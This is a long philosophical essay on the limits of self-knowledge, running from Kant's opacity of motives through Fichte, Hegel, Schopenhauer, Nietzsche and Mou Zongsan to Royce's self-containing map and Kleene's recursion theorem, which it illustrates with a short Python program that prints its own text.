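In his account of blame in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant distinguished two kinds of character. A person's empirical character is the pattern in how he acts. We learn it from experience and can use it to explain each action by what came before. His intelligible character is the character he has as a thing in itself, which we can think of but not learn from experience. According to Kant, a person's empirical character determines each of his actions before it takes place, but his intelligible character is outside time, and every action is its immediate effect.

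Kant's example is a man who tells a malicious lie that causes confusion in society. We can trace the lie to a bad upbringing, bad company, a temperament with little sense of shame, thoughtlessness, and whatever prompted him on the day. Even if we believe these causes determined the lie, we still blame him, though not for his temperament or his past. We set these aside and regard the lie as if he had begun a new series of events with it. Kant explained this by saying that we regard reason as a cause that could and should have made him act differently, whatever the other conditions were, and that the fault is entirely his at the moment he lies.

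Kant did not make room for freedom by supposing that human conduct is partly random. In a passage that Radhakrishnan (2019), in *The Duty of Knowing Oneself as One Appears*, quotes, he said that if we could investigate how people appear down to the last detail, we could predict every human action with certainty. In 1788 he compared such predictions to calculating an eclipse. He thought that someone could in principle predict the lie and still be right to blame the liar. (Whether agents can make such predictions about their own choices is a separate matter.)

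The meaning of "could have acted differently" is hard to pin down here. The lie followed from the liar's empirical character and his circumstances, so with the same past and the same laws of nature he would have told it. If his intelligible character had been different, his empirical character would have been different too, and perhaps much of his earlier life. He then seems to be responsible for far more than one lie. It is also unclear how someone could reform a character that is outside time. Kant replied that we cannot know why an intelligible character produces this particular empirical character in these circumstances. He said he had tried to show only that nature does not contradict freedom, and had not tried to prove that freedom is real or even possible. That is consistent with his claims about ignorance, but it makes our practice of blaming people depend on something nobody understands.

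### What the agent has to represent

Kant's agent can act with very little knowledge of herself. Anna has to think of herself as the one deciding, and as able to decide for reasons. She needs to have a principle in mind, such as keeping a promise when it becomes unpleasant, and be able to ask whether everyone could act on it. She also has to be aware of wanting to go home, or she would have no use for the thought that she ought to stay. To carry out her decision, she needs ordinary facts about herself, such as whether her back can handle lifting another sofa. She learns about her wants and her back from experience, so this is knowledge of herself as an appearance, and it can be rough and incomplete.

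To act, an agent does not need to know whether she is a simple soul or an organism, or what an observer would predict she will do. She also needs no proof that she is free, no explanation of how reason can move her, and no full description of her mental state. She must think of herself as free, but on Kant's view this thought is not cognition.

Kant's argument applies to agents who ask what they have reason to do, and it assumes that they can already recognise their thoughts as their own. Not all action demands this much. A cat that jumps off a hot stove has no idea of freedom, and Anna probably doesn't think about hers when she scratches her arm.

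### Hidden motives and the duty to know oneself

Suppose Anna stays and believes she did so because she had promised. Kant said in the *Groundwork* that experience can never show with certainty that someone acted from duty alone. Even if Anna examines herself strictly and finds no other motive strong enough to explain the sacrifice, she can't rule out "some covert impulse" of self-love, such as fear of her neighbour's gossip. Kant added that we like to credit ourselves with nobler motives than we have, and that the "dear self" is always turning up.

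Kant returned to the subject in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). In the introduction to its second part, which appeared in English as *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he wrote that nobody can see far enough into his own heart to be certain that his intention was pure in even a single action. He added that people often mistake for virtue the timidity that keeps them from doing wrong, and that others may have led blameless lives only because they were lucky enough to avoid temptation. Later in the book he asked who knows himself well enough to say whether the thought of duty alone moves him, or whether he is also moved by impulses that could just as easily lead to vice in other circumstances. Ware (2009), in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, calls this view the opacity thesis.

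In the same book Kant said that the first command of all duties to oneself is to know oneself. He meant knowing whether one's heart is good or evil and whether the source of one's actions is pure, not knowing one's talents. He called this a descent into the "hell of self-cognition" and thought it was the only way to become better. Kant also held that we can have a duty to do something only if we can do it. If nobody can know whether her motives are pure, it is hard to see how anyone could have a duty to find out.

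### Is this ignorance of the noumenal self?

A natural explanation of the opacity thesis is Kant's claim that we do not know ourselves as we are in ourselves. Ware distinguishes two limits on our knowledge: we cannot cognize the ultimate ground of our maxims, and we deceive ourselves about our motives because we are selfish. He suggests that self-deception is possible only because we have no objective knowledge of ourselves, but he doesn't try to explain the connection. He considers self-deception the more serious threat to the duty.

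Halper, in *Self-Knowledge and the Opacity Thesis in Kant's Doctrine of Virtue* (2023), explains the connection through causation. To act from duty, a person must perform an action in the sensible world from a principle that belongs to her noumenal self. Kant held that there can be no theory of how the intelligible causes anything in the sensible world, so we can't identify any particular action as done from duty. Acting from vanity or greed, however, needs only ordinary causes, which we can find in experience.

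This explains part of what Kant said. If acting from duty involves a noumenal cause, no observation could prove that someone has acted from duty. But it does not explain the reason he gave in the *Groundwork*, that some other motive may be hidden. A fear of gossip is a state in time, and belongs to Anna as she appears. She might overlook it today and discover it next week, or a friend might point it out. So even if Kant was wrong about things in themselves, Anna could still be deceived about why she stayed. And even if she were perfectly honest about her feelings, she would not learn from this what she is in herself.

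The explanation may also be too broad. In a footnote to the *Critique of Pure Reason* that Radhakrishnan cites, Kant wrote that the real morality of actions, "their merit and guilt", is entirely hidden from us, even in our own case. If we can't know the ground of our conduct because it is noumenal, that should be as true when we act badly as when we act well. In the passages about the dear self, by contrast, Kant warns us only against thinking too well of ourselves.

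### Would acting from duty still make sense?

In *Kant on moral self-opacity* (2020), Berg argues that a strong opacity thesis would make acting from duty unintelligible. On Kant's account, a person acts from a representation of a principle and can always become conscious of that representation. She acts from duty only if she is conscious of the moral law determining her will. If Anna could not know that she was staying because she had promised, it would be odd to say that this was her reason for staying.

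Berg concludes that we need not attribute the strong thesis to Kant. He worried about how common self-deception is, but that does not imply that we cannot know our grounds. Berg thinks opacity belongs to bad action, for a reason unrelated to noumena. Someone who acts badly is pursuing happiness, which is so indeterminate a goal that they cannot fully represent to themselves what they are doing.

Halper replies that being conscious of the moral law while acting is different from being conscious that the law is why one acts. A feeling of respect for the law can't show why one acts either. Kant thought that reflecting on the law is enough to produce this feeling, so Anna might feel it while acting only from fear of gossip. Halper also cites Kant's statement that in any deed it remains hidden from the agent how much pure moral content his disposition had.

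The two sides may be closer than they seem. Kant denied that we can be certain duty alone moved us, or know how much of our motive was pure. His view still allows Anna to know what she is doing and what she takes her reason to be. She can know that she is keeping a promise, and that the promise matters to her, without knowing whether it would have kept her there if her neighbour had been more discreet. This is enough to make sense of acting for a reason, but it is less than Berg wants, since she holds that someone who acts from duty can know that the moral law is the ground of her will.

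### How anyone could fulfil the duty

Kant suggested in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) that people should infer their character from their conduct over a long period. Ware objects that it is unclear whether this means a month of good deeds, two years or half a lifetime, and that someone who reforms a week before he dies will never have the evidence. Past deeds also don't show how a person would behave under greater pressure. Kant later proposed that the person should compare his whole life before and after his reform, as if facing a judge. That makes a long record less important, but he still has to interpret his deeds, and he may flatter himself. Ware's example is Oscar Wilde's Dorian Gray, who spares a girl from a scandal and feels that he has become a better man. His portrait shows him that he did it out of vanity and curiosity.

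Ware bases his solution on Kant's theory of conscience. Kant said I can be mistaken about what my duty is, but not about whether I have submitted the matter to my own judgment. On this reading, conscience judges how honestly I have examined myself. It can give me a conviction, which is less than knowledge, that I have examined my life with care, but it doesn't show me that my heart is pure. Ware thinks this conviction is the most we can ask for.

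Radhakrishnan makes the serious objection that a judge who relies on conviction is no better protected against self-love than the person he is judging. Perhaps Anna can't be wrong about whether she has thought about her motives, but she can easily be wrong about whether she has thought about them *well*. She might, for instance, have gone over the promise several times and never asked herself about the gossip. Kant's claim that conscience cannot err is most plausible when applied to whether she has thought about her motives at all, but the duty seems to require thinking about them well.

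Radhakrishnan argues that the duty concerns only oneself as one appears. Anna can observe her feelings, compare her past actions with what she ought to have done, and watch other people. Kant also recommended history, biographies, novels and travel books for learning about human beings. She may learn that anger overwhelms her before she can think, or that she makes good resolutions but doesn't keep them. Such knowledge has no scientific certainty, but it helps her to do better. A covert fear of gossip is also an appearance, so it is right to look for it among appearances. Radhakrishnan is less convincing when he says that careful reflection can largely avoid self-deception, because people also deceive themselves while reflecting. Kant's command was also to find out whether the source of one's actions is pure, and he said that experience cannot settle this.

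Halper limits the opacity thesis instead. He argues that it rules out only knowing that one has acted from a good motive, and that the duty is to know one's failings and one's standing as a being with moral obligations. He borrows an example from Emer O'Hagan. A woman who believes that people should help each other sees her colleague Ted trying to open his office door with a load of books and a mug of coffee. She realises that she will miss the lift if she helps him, and decides that she owes nothing to Ted, who would never go out of his way for her. Halper thinks that she could discover her selfishness by reflecting on this, though reflecting would be unpleasant and she would be tempted to avoid it. His view that we can know our motives when we don't act well is nearly the opposite of Berg's, which is that we can know them when we do.

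Halper's view works for wrong actions. If Anna walks out and breaks her promise, knowing that she should stay, she can be sure that she didn't leave from duty. The view works less well for right actions done for doubtful reasons. To know that she stayed *only* because of the gossip, Anna would have to know that duty did not move her. On Halper's own explanation, this means knowing that no noumenal cause was at work, and she can't know that any better than she can know that one was. Someone who despises herself may also wrongly see selfishness in everything she does.

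In *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Self-Knowledge*, MacKenzie (2025) argues that examining oneself has moral value even when it fails. By trying to learn about her moral character, a person affirms that she has moral worth and is responsible for what she does. The attempt also contributes to the unity she needs to be a moral agent at all, which helps to explain why Kant put the duty to know oneself first. If trying matters most, this duty conflicts much less with the opacity thesis. But Kant expected self-knowledge to remove obstacles to becoming better, and an attempt that finds no obstacles can't do that. A failed attempt can also do harm if it leaves someone as pleased with himself as Dorian Gray was.

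Anna doesn't need to settle any of this before she decides what to do, because the opacity thesis concerns her motives. If she finds out on Sunday that she stayed mainly out of fear, she will still have carried the boxes and been right to think that she should.

### Knowing oneself through what one does

Kant's two ways of being conscious of oneself, through thinking and through inner sense, do not fit together easily. Khurana (2019) argues in *'I do not cognize myself through being conscious of myself as thinking'* that we need both to know anything about ourselves, so they are not two separate kinds of self-knowledge. In thinking I am conscious of myself as active, but inner sense shows me only what my activity has produced, which Khurana compares to a symptom or a trace of the thinker. What appears seems to be a different kind of thing from what I was trying to know, so it isn't enough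 to say that we know everything only as it appears.

He thinks this tension remains a problem as long as we only want to observe ourselves, but becomes productive when we act. In Kant's moral philosophy, uniting the two selves is a task. The moral law requires me to give the world I perceive, including my own conduct and habits, a form that reason could approve. If I do this, what I later observe in myself expresses what I decided, and I come to know myself "through my deeds". Anna notices that she is resentful, decides to stay, and makes an effort to be civil. By the afternoon, her conduct shows both her mood and what she decided to do about it.

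Khurana admits that Kant says too little about how this works. The opacity thesis also limits what Anna can learn from her deeds. If she stays and is civil, she knows that she has kept her promise, and perhaps that she is better at controlling her temper than she had thought. But someone who was afraid of gossip would have done the same things, so she cannot tell from them whether she acted from duty.

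Kraus, in *Kant on Self-Knowledge and Self-Formation* (2020), gives ordinary self-observation a similar practical side, though she largely leaves agency aside. She argues that psychological persons form themselves in the course of their mental lives, rather than existing fully formed for inner sense to discover. They are guided by what Kant called the idea of the soul, the idea of all one's mental states as belonging to a single whole. Kant denied that this idea gives us knowledge of a simple substance, but on Kraus's reading we can still use it to guide how we try to understand ourselves. If Anna thinks of herself as generous and then catches herself resenting a neighbour who needs help, she should look for an account of herself that makes sense of both, rather than just record two facts, and may have to revise her opinion of her generosity.

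In her chapter *The Demands of Theoretical Reason and Self-Knowledge*, Kraus distinguishes several levels of self-knowledge. The highest would be a complete comprehension of myself, based on the idea of myself as a whole and including a complete and adequate concept of me as an individual. Nobody can reach this level, but it sets the standard for the lower ones, since we are supposed to bring what we know about ourselves closer to it. Kraus takes no position on what the self is in itself, so the knowledge we cannot reach here is complete knowledge of the phenomenal self, which Anna would have if she could light up every dark place on Kant's map of the mind.

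Kraus's account depends partly on her claim that we cannot apply the category of substance to the soul, and can only use the idea of the soul as a guide. Frierson (2022), in *What Is the Idea of the Soul?*, agrees that we need the idea to investigate inner experience, but argues that the category applies as well. If he is right, there is a lasting empirical self to know, much as Chignell holds, and people do less to form themselves than Kraus suggests. A complete description of that self could still serve as a standard. If Kraus is right, the standard is harder to specify, because a complete description of Anna would have to cover a person who is still taking shape.

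## From 1794: attempts to know the self in itself

Kant thought that however completely Anna could describe herself as she appears, she would not know what she is in herself. Some of his successors thought people could know this, at least in part, and others denied there was anything further to know.

### Fichte: the self as an activity

Johann Gottlieb Fichte (1762–1814) first read Kant in 1790, while giving private lessons on him. By 1794 he was teaching at the University of Jena and had his own system, which he believed was true to the spirit of Kant's. Its first principle is that "the I posits itself". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johann Gottlieb Fichte* (2001), to posit something is just to be aware of it. Fichte therefore meant that an I exists only in being aware of itself, not that it creates whatever it is conscious of. A table can exist without any awareness,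 but an I cannot exist first and become self-aware later. Fichte used the word *Tathandlung*, roughly "fact/act", for something that is both an action and its own result.

The German philosopher Dieter Henrich argued in 1966 that Fichte had a good reason for this odd claim. Many philosophers had assumed that I become conscious of myself by turning my attention back on myself. Dews (2025), in *Commemorating Dieter Henrich*, uses a security monitor in a shop to illustrate the problem with this view. Suppose Anna glances up and realises that she is the woman on the screen, because the woman has her haircut and her coat. She must already know that the haircut and the coat are *hers*. Looking inward wouldn't help, since she would still have to recognise what she found there as herself. Sa Pereira, in *Fichte's Original Insight Reviewed*, describes the result as either a regress or a vicious circle.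 Fichte concluded that we must already have some self-awareness before we turn our attention on ourselves.

Henrich thought Kant had made the same mistake as everyone else. That may be unfair, because apperception, as Kant described it, requires no separate look inward.

Fichte called this original self-awareness intellectual intuition, which Kant had denied to humans. He agreed with Kant that we have no such intuition of things outside us. But according to Griswold in *Fichte's Modification of Kant's Transcendental Idealism in the Wissenschaftslehre of 1794*, Fichte thought Kant needed an intellectual intuition of the self to explain how the "I think" accompanies my representations, how I am conscious of being the same through time, and how I am conscious of the moral law.

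It is a strange sort of intuition, though, because nobody ever has it by itself. Fichte said that concepts and sensory intuitions always accompany it, and that we are never conscious of it as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that he inferred it as a condition of ordinary consciousness. But an intuition, in Kant's sense, presents its object, and one that I can only infer does not seem to do this. (Fichte confused matters by using the same term for the philosopher's reflection on the I, and for our everyday awareness of moral obligation. We are conscious of both of these.)

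Kant publicly rejected Fichte's system in 1799, calling it "totally indefensible" (quoted in Bruno 2022). He argued that Fichte had relied on the pure logic of the I, and that knowledge of a real object cannot be derived from logic.

Fichte probably did not get beyond Kant's bare consciousness "that I am". He added that I am active, but Kant had already granted that I can represent my thinking as my own act. Fichte's larger addition was to deny that the I is a thing or a substance. He held that it is only what it posits itself to be. On this view I have no hidden inner nature, because there is nothing behind the activity. The denial also protects Fichte from the objection that a substance would have to exist before it could do anything, including produce itself. But I can't establish the denial just by being aware of my activity. Kant's argument against the rationalists applies here too,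 since there could be a substance even if the word "I" doesn't reveal one.

Fichte did not claim that the I could know everything about itself. He thought that any actual I is finite and embodied, and can be conscious of itself only by running into a limit that it did not make. Philosophy can show that there must be such a limit, but not why I am this individual rather than another. He also did not think he could prove that he was free, but started from his freedom because he thought he was morally obliged not to doubt it. Anna would therefore learn from Fichte that she is an activity and must regard herself as free, but not what she will do on Saturday or why.

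Fichte kept revising his account for the rest of his life, partly because it kept running into the problem he had found in other people's accounts. Dews follows Henrich in distinguishing three versions. In the first, the I simply posits itself, but an activity can produce itself without knowing that it does so. In the second, the I posits itself *as* positing itself. This adds the missing knowledge, but Fichte again has to explain how the I recognises the activity in its knowledge of it. In the third, the I is an activity "in which an eye is implanted", a metaphor for seeing that belongs to the activity from the start. Henrich thought this version led Fichte to accept that the I has a ground which it cannot explain from its own standpoint. If Henrich is right, Fichte tried to make the self transparent to itself but ended up with an account in which part of it stays hidden from it. *From Being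 Reflexive to Absolute Reflection* (Schick 2021) defends the early theory against Henrich by reading it as a modified version of the view that self-consciousness is reflection.

### Hegel: nothing left over to know

Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel (1770–1831) thought that Fichte had started from an abstraction. In *The Difference Between Fichte's and Schelling's System of Philosophy* (1801), he argued that if we oppose the pure thinking of oneself to ordinary experience, we have only a concept from which we have removed everything particular.

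Hegel later made a similar criticism of the thing in itself. In his *Encyclopaedia* (1817, later revised), he said that we arrive at it by taking an object and leaving out everything we perceive in it or feel about it, and every definite thought we have of it. What remains is completely empty, and is itself a product of our thinking. He compared it to the *caput mortuum*, the alchemists' name for the worthless residue left in the flask. He thought nothing was easier to know than the thing in itself, so he was surprised to read so often that we cannot know it.

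Anna could do the same to herself. If she leaves out her anger, her promise, her habits and her past, there is nothing left to say about the Anna who remains. On Hegel's view, she has not discovered a hidden self, so she should not feel that she is missing one.

A Kantian can reply that an empty concept may still be a concept of something. I may know only that a locked drawer has "contents", and it may still be full. But I also know what sort of thing people keep in drawers and what it would be like to open one. We know nothing like this about the thing in itself, because we defined it by excluding every way we know things. Hegel's criticism is damaging if the hidden self is supposed to explain something. It is less damaging to Kant's negative concept of a noumenon, and Allison's Kant could accept the criticism. It doesn't refute Langton's Kant, though Langton does need to answer Hegel with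 an argument that things must have intrinsic natures.

Hegel also gave a positive account of self-knowledge in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). He wrote that the true being of a person is his deed, and that an individual can't know what he is until he has acted. He criticized people who console themselves for what they have done by thinking of their inner excellence. In his view, if Anna breaks her promises whenever keeping them becomes unpleasant, she has no loyal inner self that her actions fail to show.

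Deeds also need other people to interpret them. Hegel held that I can be fully conscious of myself only if others whom I recognise also recognise me. He imagined two people who fight to the death for recognition, until one gives in and becomes the other's servant. The winner is now recognised, but by someone whose opinion he doesn't respect, so it means little to him. The servant, who has to work, begins to see himself in the things he makes. Similarly, Anna can carry boxes alone, but she can keep a promise only among people who have a practice of promising. Her neighbour may also notice something Anna missed about how she kept it, such as how often she sighed.

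Duty and fear of gossip can produce the same deed, which is also a difficulty for Khurana's account of knowing oneself through deeds. Hegel can tell Anna to look at more deeds, including what she does when nobody is likely to talk. But she may never face a situation in which the two motives would lead her to act differently, and the people around her may be wrong about her. If Hegel is right, nothing about Anna is unknowable in principle, but she has to wait to find out. On Friday evening, when she most wants to know whether she is reliable, there is not yet a fact about what she does on Saturday.

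### Schopenhauer: the self as will

Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) despised Hegel and kept the idea of the thing in itself. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818, with a second volume in 1844), he agreed with Kant that we can never reach it by studying objects, however carefully. But he thought that each of us also *is* a thing in itself, and that this gives us another way to reach it, which he compared to a secret passage into a fortress that nobody could take by assault.

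Schopenhauer's evidence is that I know my own body in two ways. When I raise my arm, I can watch it go up, as anyone else can, but I also know the movement from within, as something I will. He held that the willing and the movement are a single event, which I know both as an object and directly, so the willing doesn't come first and cause the movement. A plan for the future is therefore not yet an act of will. On Friday Anna can only think about what she is going to will, and she wills it when she lifts the first box. Schopenhauer used "will" broadly, to include hope, fear, love, hatred and whatever else makes up our pleasure and pain.

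Schopenhauer thought that this inner knowledge of the will was incomplete. I am aware of my willing in time, though not in space, and he thought that I do not need the concept of cause to perceive it. Because I know my will only in one act after another and never as a whole, I have to learn my character from experience, and I never finish. All knowing also requires a knower and something known. Even in self-consciousness, the intellect knows the will but cannot know itself as the knower. Schopenhauer concluded that the I is opaque and "remains a riddle to itself". In willing, I still know the thing in itself only as it appears to me, though "in the very thinnest of veils". He said that nobody could ever answer what the will is apart from being known.

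Schopenhauer observed that people may want something for years without admitting it, and find out only when they get it. In his example, a man inherits money when a relative dies and learns from his own joy, with some shame, what he had been hoping for. So even if Schopenhauer is right that my inner nature is will, I can still be wrong about what I want.

Schopenhauer's concession about time also creates a problem for his main claim, because it makes willing, as I know it, one more appearance. He accepts this and says that willing is the appearance closest to the thing in itself. But to know this, he would have to compare the two, and he can't. Being the thing in itself isn't enough for us to know it, since Anna's liver is part of her and she has no inner knowledge of it. Schopenhauer's claim that inner knowledge is free of causality is also hard to accept, since he elsewhere described the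 action of motives as causality seen from within.

Schopenhauer went on to claim that the inner nature of everything is will. My body is the one object I know from both the inside and the outside. Other objects look much the same from the outside, so either they also have an inner side or they are nothing but my representations. He thought only a madman could seriously believe the second. Since will is the only inner nature I know, I should suppose that theirs is will too. He applied this to other people and animals, and then to plants, crystals and falling stones, though he didn't think that stones have wishes. He compared the will in a stone and the will in a person to the lowest audible note and the same note ten octaves higher.

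This inference is weak. Even if other things must have an inner nature, it doesn't have to be like mine, and a single example is a poor basis for a conclusion about the whole universe. Schopenhauer answered that we should judge the theory as we judge the solution to a cipher. If we assign meanings to unknown letters and the whole document becomes readable, we don't think this is a coincidence. But such a solution is convincing because almost any other key produces nonsense. Schopenhauer removes awareness, purpose and motive from "will" so that the word can apply to gravity, and it is then hard to think of anything it would not fit.

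If Schopenhauer were right, Anna would know something about her inner nature, which Kant had thought impossible, but that knowledge would not include what makes her different from anyone else. He held that more than one thing can exist only in space and time, so the will in itself, which is outside both, is one and the same in her, her neighbour and the sofa.

### Nietzsche: the inner world as interpretation

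Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) admired Schopenhauer when he was young, but came to think that Schopenhauer had adopted a popular prejudice about the will. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he argued that willing seems simple and familiar only because we have one word for it. In his view, it includes various bodily sensations, a commanding thought, and the pleasure of feeling in charge.

In a note from 1888, Nietzsche wrote that what we observe through "the famous 'inner sense'" is as great an illusion as any. Riccardi, in *Inner opacity. Nietzsche on Introspection and Agency*, points out that this is unusual, because philosophers who doubt that we know the outer world usually take for granted that we know how it seems to us, and Nietzsche doubted that as well. He had already written in *Daybreak* (1881) that our actions are never what they appear to us to be.

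Kant had attributed the limits of self-knowledge to the form of inner sense, which is time. In a section added to *The Gay Science* in 1887, Nietzsche attributed them to language and need. He argued that early humans were weak and had to ask one another for help, and that consciousness developed so that they could know what distressed them and put it into words. As a result, we become conscious only of what we can communicate, in terms that suit everyone. Our actions are "incomparably and utterly personal", but they no longer seem so once we are conscious of them. Riccardi thinks Nietzsche must mean *self*-consciousness here, because a cat can see a sausage without knowing any words.

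On Riccardi's reading, it follows that I don't know my own mind more directly than I know other people's. Nietzsche suggested in *Daybreak* that even an animal learns to look back on itself by first learning how it affects other animals. Humans do something similar with a shared vocabulary. When Anna notices that she is "resentful", she is using a word she learned for people in general. For Nietzsche, what actually moves her to go home is a struggle among many drives, most of which she has no name for.

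We also get the order of events wrong. In *Twilight of the Idols*, which he wrote in 1888, Nietzsche described a sleeper who hears a distant cannon shot and has a dream in which a whole story leads up to the shot. The shot came first, and the dreamer supplied its causes afterwards. He thought that we do the same when we are awake and explain our moods. (Psychologists have since tested whether people invent reasons for their own acts in this way.)

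Nietzsche agreed with Kant that we observe ourselves only as we appear. But in the same section of *The Gay Science* he refused to contrast appearances with things in themselves, because he thought we don't know nearly enough to be entitled to the distinction. On this view, the things Anna fails to see when she looks inward, such as her drives and the state of her body, are part of the ordinary world. In a notebook from 1885 he described the intellect as a simplifying apparatus and called the true world of causes "unutterably more complicated", but he also thought that studying the body gives some idea of it.

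This makes the limit quite different from Kant's. If introspection is like a crude map, somebody might draw a better one, and a physiologist or an observant neighbour might know more about Anna's motives than she does. Kant's limit would remain however good the map became. But Nietzsche must now explain how he knows that the map is crude. He can't have found his drives by introspection, and "drive" is itself a word he shares with everyone else. He can treat drives as a hypothesis to explain behaviour, as he often seems to, but then he should be less certain that consciousness *always* falsifies. Without an accurate account to compare it with, he can say at most that it often leaves things out.

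Nietzsche began *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) with the sentence "We are unknown to ourselves, we knowers". He wrote that we have never looked for ourselves because our minds are always elsewhere. He compared us to a man who starts up when the clock has just struck twelve, asks himself what hour it was, and then miscounts the strokes. Nietzsche went on to say that we must *necessarily* remain strangers to ourselves, even though the problem he described sounds like one that more attention could cure.

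### Mou Zongsan: intellectual intuition in moral awareness

Mou Zongsan (1909–1995), a leading New Confucian philosopher who translated all three of Kant's *Critiques* into Chinese, thought Kant was wrong to deny that humans have intellectual intuition. In *Phenomena and Thing-in-Itself* (1975), he wrote that if Kant were right, all of Chinese philosophy would collapse. Confucians believe that an ordinary person can become a sage through moral effort. Mou thought this was possible only if people can know their own will and motives as they really are.

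Mou's evidence was moral experience. The ancient Confucian Mencius said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and not from a wish to please the child's parents or be praised by neighbours. According to Mou, when a person feels this alarm, her moral mind awakens and confirms itself in the same moment. She does not infer that she has a moral nature from observing a mental state. He held that this is an intuition because she is directly aware of something real, and that it is intellectual because the feeling does not come from the senses and is identical with reason.

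Mou took this to change several of Kant's conclusions. Kant could only assume that we are free, whereas Mou thought that we are directly aware of our freedom when we respond morally. Mou also understood things in themselves in terms of value. In his view, I know things as appearances when I cling to the distinction between myself and them, but when I let go of it, I meet the same things as they are in themselves, as having moral worth. He concluded that human beings are finite but can become infinite. He thought Kant had missed this because Kant had inherited from Christianity the idea of an absolute gap between God and his creatures.

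Critics object that Mou changed the meaning of Kant's terms. Kant's intellectual intuition would create its object, but feeling alarm for the child doesn't create the child. Stephan Schmidt adds that Mou translated from English versions, and that his Chinese word for "intuition" loses the German word *Anschauung*'s connection with looking. Mou could accept that he means something different by intellectual intuition and still claim that we have it, but that wouldn't show that Kant was wrong to deny that we have it in Kant's sense.

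Mou also has to answer Kant's doubts about motives. Mencius says that the person at the well is not thinking of the neighbours, which is believable because there is no time to. Anna had all of Saturday morning to think about her neighbour, who gossips. If she feels moved to stay, Mou would want to know whether the feeling comes from her moral mind or from an ordinary wish to be liked. For him, a feeling from the moral mind is a direct awareness of her true self, while a wish to be liked is only a passing state. She would need some way to tell them apart other than feeling sure, since people who flatter themselves often feel sure too.

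Even if she could tell, much about herself would remain unknown to her. Mou held that the moral mind is fundamentally the same in everyone, so when Anna becomes aware of it, she goes beyond herself as a separate individual. She might then know why she ought to stay, and that she is free to do so, but have no better idea how long her temper will last.

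## From 1899: can an agent contain a complete description of itself?

Anna might give up on knowing her inner nature but still want a complete description of herself as she appears, including every memory and mood. If she kept this description in her mind, it would be part of her, so it would have to describe itself too. Whether this makes a complete self-description impossible depends on what the description has to include.

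### Royce's map of England

The American philosopher Josiah Royce (1855–1916) approached the problem through an example about maps in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, a long essay he added to *The World and the Individual* (1899). The book grew out of his lectures at the University of Aberdeen, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Josiah Royce (1855—1916)* describes it as the apparent culmination of his work.

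Suppose someone levels a piece of ground in England and draws a perfectly exact map of the country on it. Every detail on the surface of England, natural or artificial, must have its own counterpart on the map. The map is one of those details, so it must include a smaller map of itself. That map must include a still smaller one, and so on. If an observer with perfect eyesight found a map with no smaller map inside it, she would know that the original map was not exact.

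Royce admitted that nobody could draw such a map, but he wanted to know whether the idea of one made sense. The British philosopher F. H. Bradley had dismissed space, time and the self as not fully real, partly because thinking about them leads to endless series. Royce replied that a single plan, to draw an exact map of England within England, fixes the whole endless series of maps at once. Nobody could finish drawing the maps one after another, but the plan already determines what each one contains and the point towards which they shrink.

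Royce borrowed a definition of infinity from the mathematician Richard Dedekind. A collection is infinite if we can pair all its members, one to one, with the members of only a part of it. For example, we can pair the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the even numbers 2, 4, 6 and so on, which are only some of the whole numbers. This seems to contradict the belief that a whole is always greater than its part. Royce answered that people had formed this belief by thinking about finite collections, and that it holds only for them.

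Critics since Aristotle had also objected that an endless series can't be complete, because it has no last member. Royce replied that a series can be complete in two senses, either because it has a last member or because every member its definition requires is present. The series of maps can't be complete in the first sense, and *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* concedes that not even God could reach the end of it by counting, but it could be complete in the second. This is a good answer, and mathematicians now routinely treat infinite collections this way. Royce's distinction shows that a perfect map would involve no contradiction, though not that anything in the world contains one.

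Dedekind's definition also explains why a finite map can't be complete point by point. Suppose England consists of a million smallest parts and the map takes up a thousand of them. An exact map needs a million different counterparts, but this one has only a thousand parts, so some parts of England must share a counterpart or go without one. Making the map bigger doesn't help unless it covers the whole country.

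Royce mentioned two ways in which a finite thing can still represent itself. A map can be inexact, as all real maps are, and then it doesn't have to show itself at all. Or a thing can use all of its parts to represent the whole, as when four objects in a row each stand for the one before, with the first standing for the last. This representation is finite and exact, but it uses every part, so if Anna's mind represented itself this way, no part of it would be left to think about boxes.

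Royce thought the self had the same structure. If I think "Today is Tuesday", I can also think that this is one of my thoughts, and then that this reflection is one of my thoughts too. He held that complete self-consciousness about even the first thought would include the whole endless series. He believed that reality as a whole, which he called the Absolute, is a self that achieves this, though human beings don't from moment to moment.

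Complete self-knowledge probably doesn't require so much. Kant asked only that the "I think" be *able* to accompany my thoughts. If Anna knows that today is Tuesday and could recognise any further reflection as hers, she doesn't seem to be missing anything just because she hasn't gone through a million of them. Royce's own remark that one plan fixes the whole series also suggests that a description may not need a separate part for every part of what it describes, if it includes a rule for producing those parts.

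### A program that prints itself

In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved that a finite computer program can obtain its own entire text. He stated and proved the result in two lines of a short note, according to Moschovakis in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*.

The result is surprising because a machine seems to need to be more complicated than anything it makes, which would mean that no machine could copy itself. *The Recursion Theorem* points out that this is hard to reconcile with the fact that living things reproduce, if living things are machines.

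Programmers have written many short programs that print their own text. One in the language Python is:

```
a = ['print("a =", a)', 'for line in a: print(line)']
print("a =", a)
for line in a: print(line)
```

Line 1 creates a list called `a`, which contains two pieces of text. They are exact copies of lines 2 and 3.

Line 2 prints `a =` and then the list, with its brackets and quotation marks. The result is identical to line 1.

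Line 3 prints each piece of text in the list without the outer quotation marks. This produces line 2 and then line 3, so the whole program is now on the screen.

The list doesn't contain a copy of line 1. If it had to, it would also have to contain a copy of itself, which is Royce's problem. The program avoids this by using the list twice, once to display it as a list and once to print its contents. *Self Aware Programs* gives a one-line Haskell program that works on the same principle.

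Kleene's theorem covers much more than printing. For any task that a program can perform on the text of a program, some program performs it on its own text. For example, one program counts the characters in its own text. Moschovakis gives a proof of the theorem that is only a few symbols long.

1. Write a program B that takes the text of any program, t, as its input.
2. B first works out the text of a new program, which consists of t with t's own text already supplied as its input. B then counts the characters in that new program.
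3. Now supply B with B's own text, and call the resulting program C.
4. When C runs, it works out the text of "B with B's own text already supplied". That is the text of C, so C counts its own characters.

In symbols, if S(t, u) is program t with u already supplied, then B, when given t, performs its task on S(t, t), and C is S(B, B). We could replace counting with any other task a computer can do, such as searching the text for errors.

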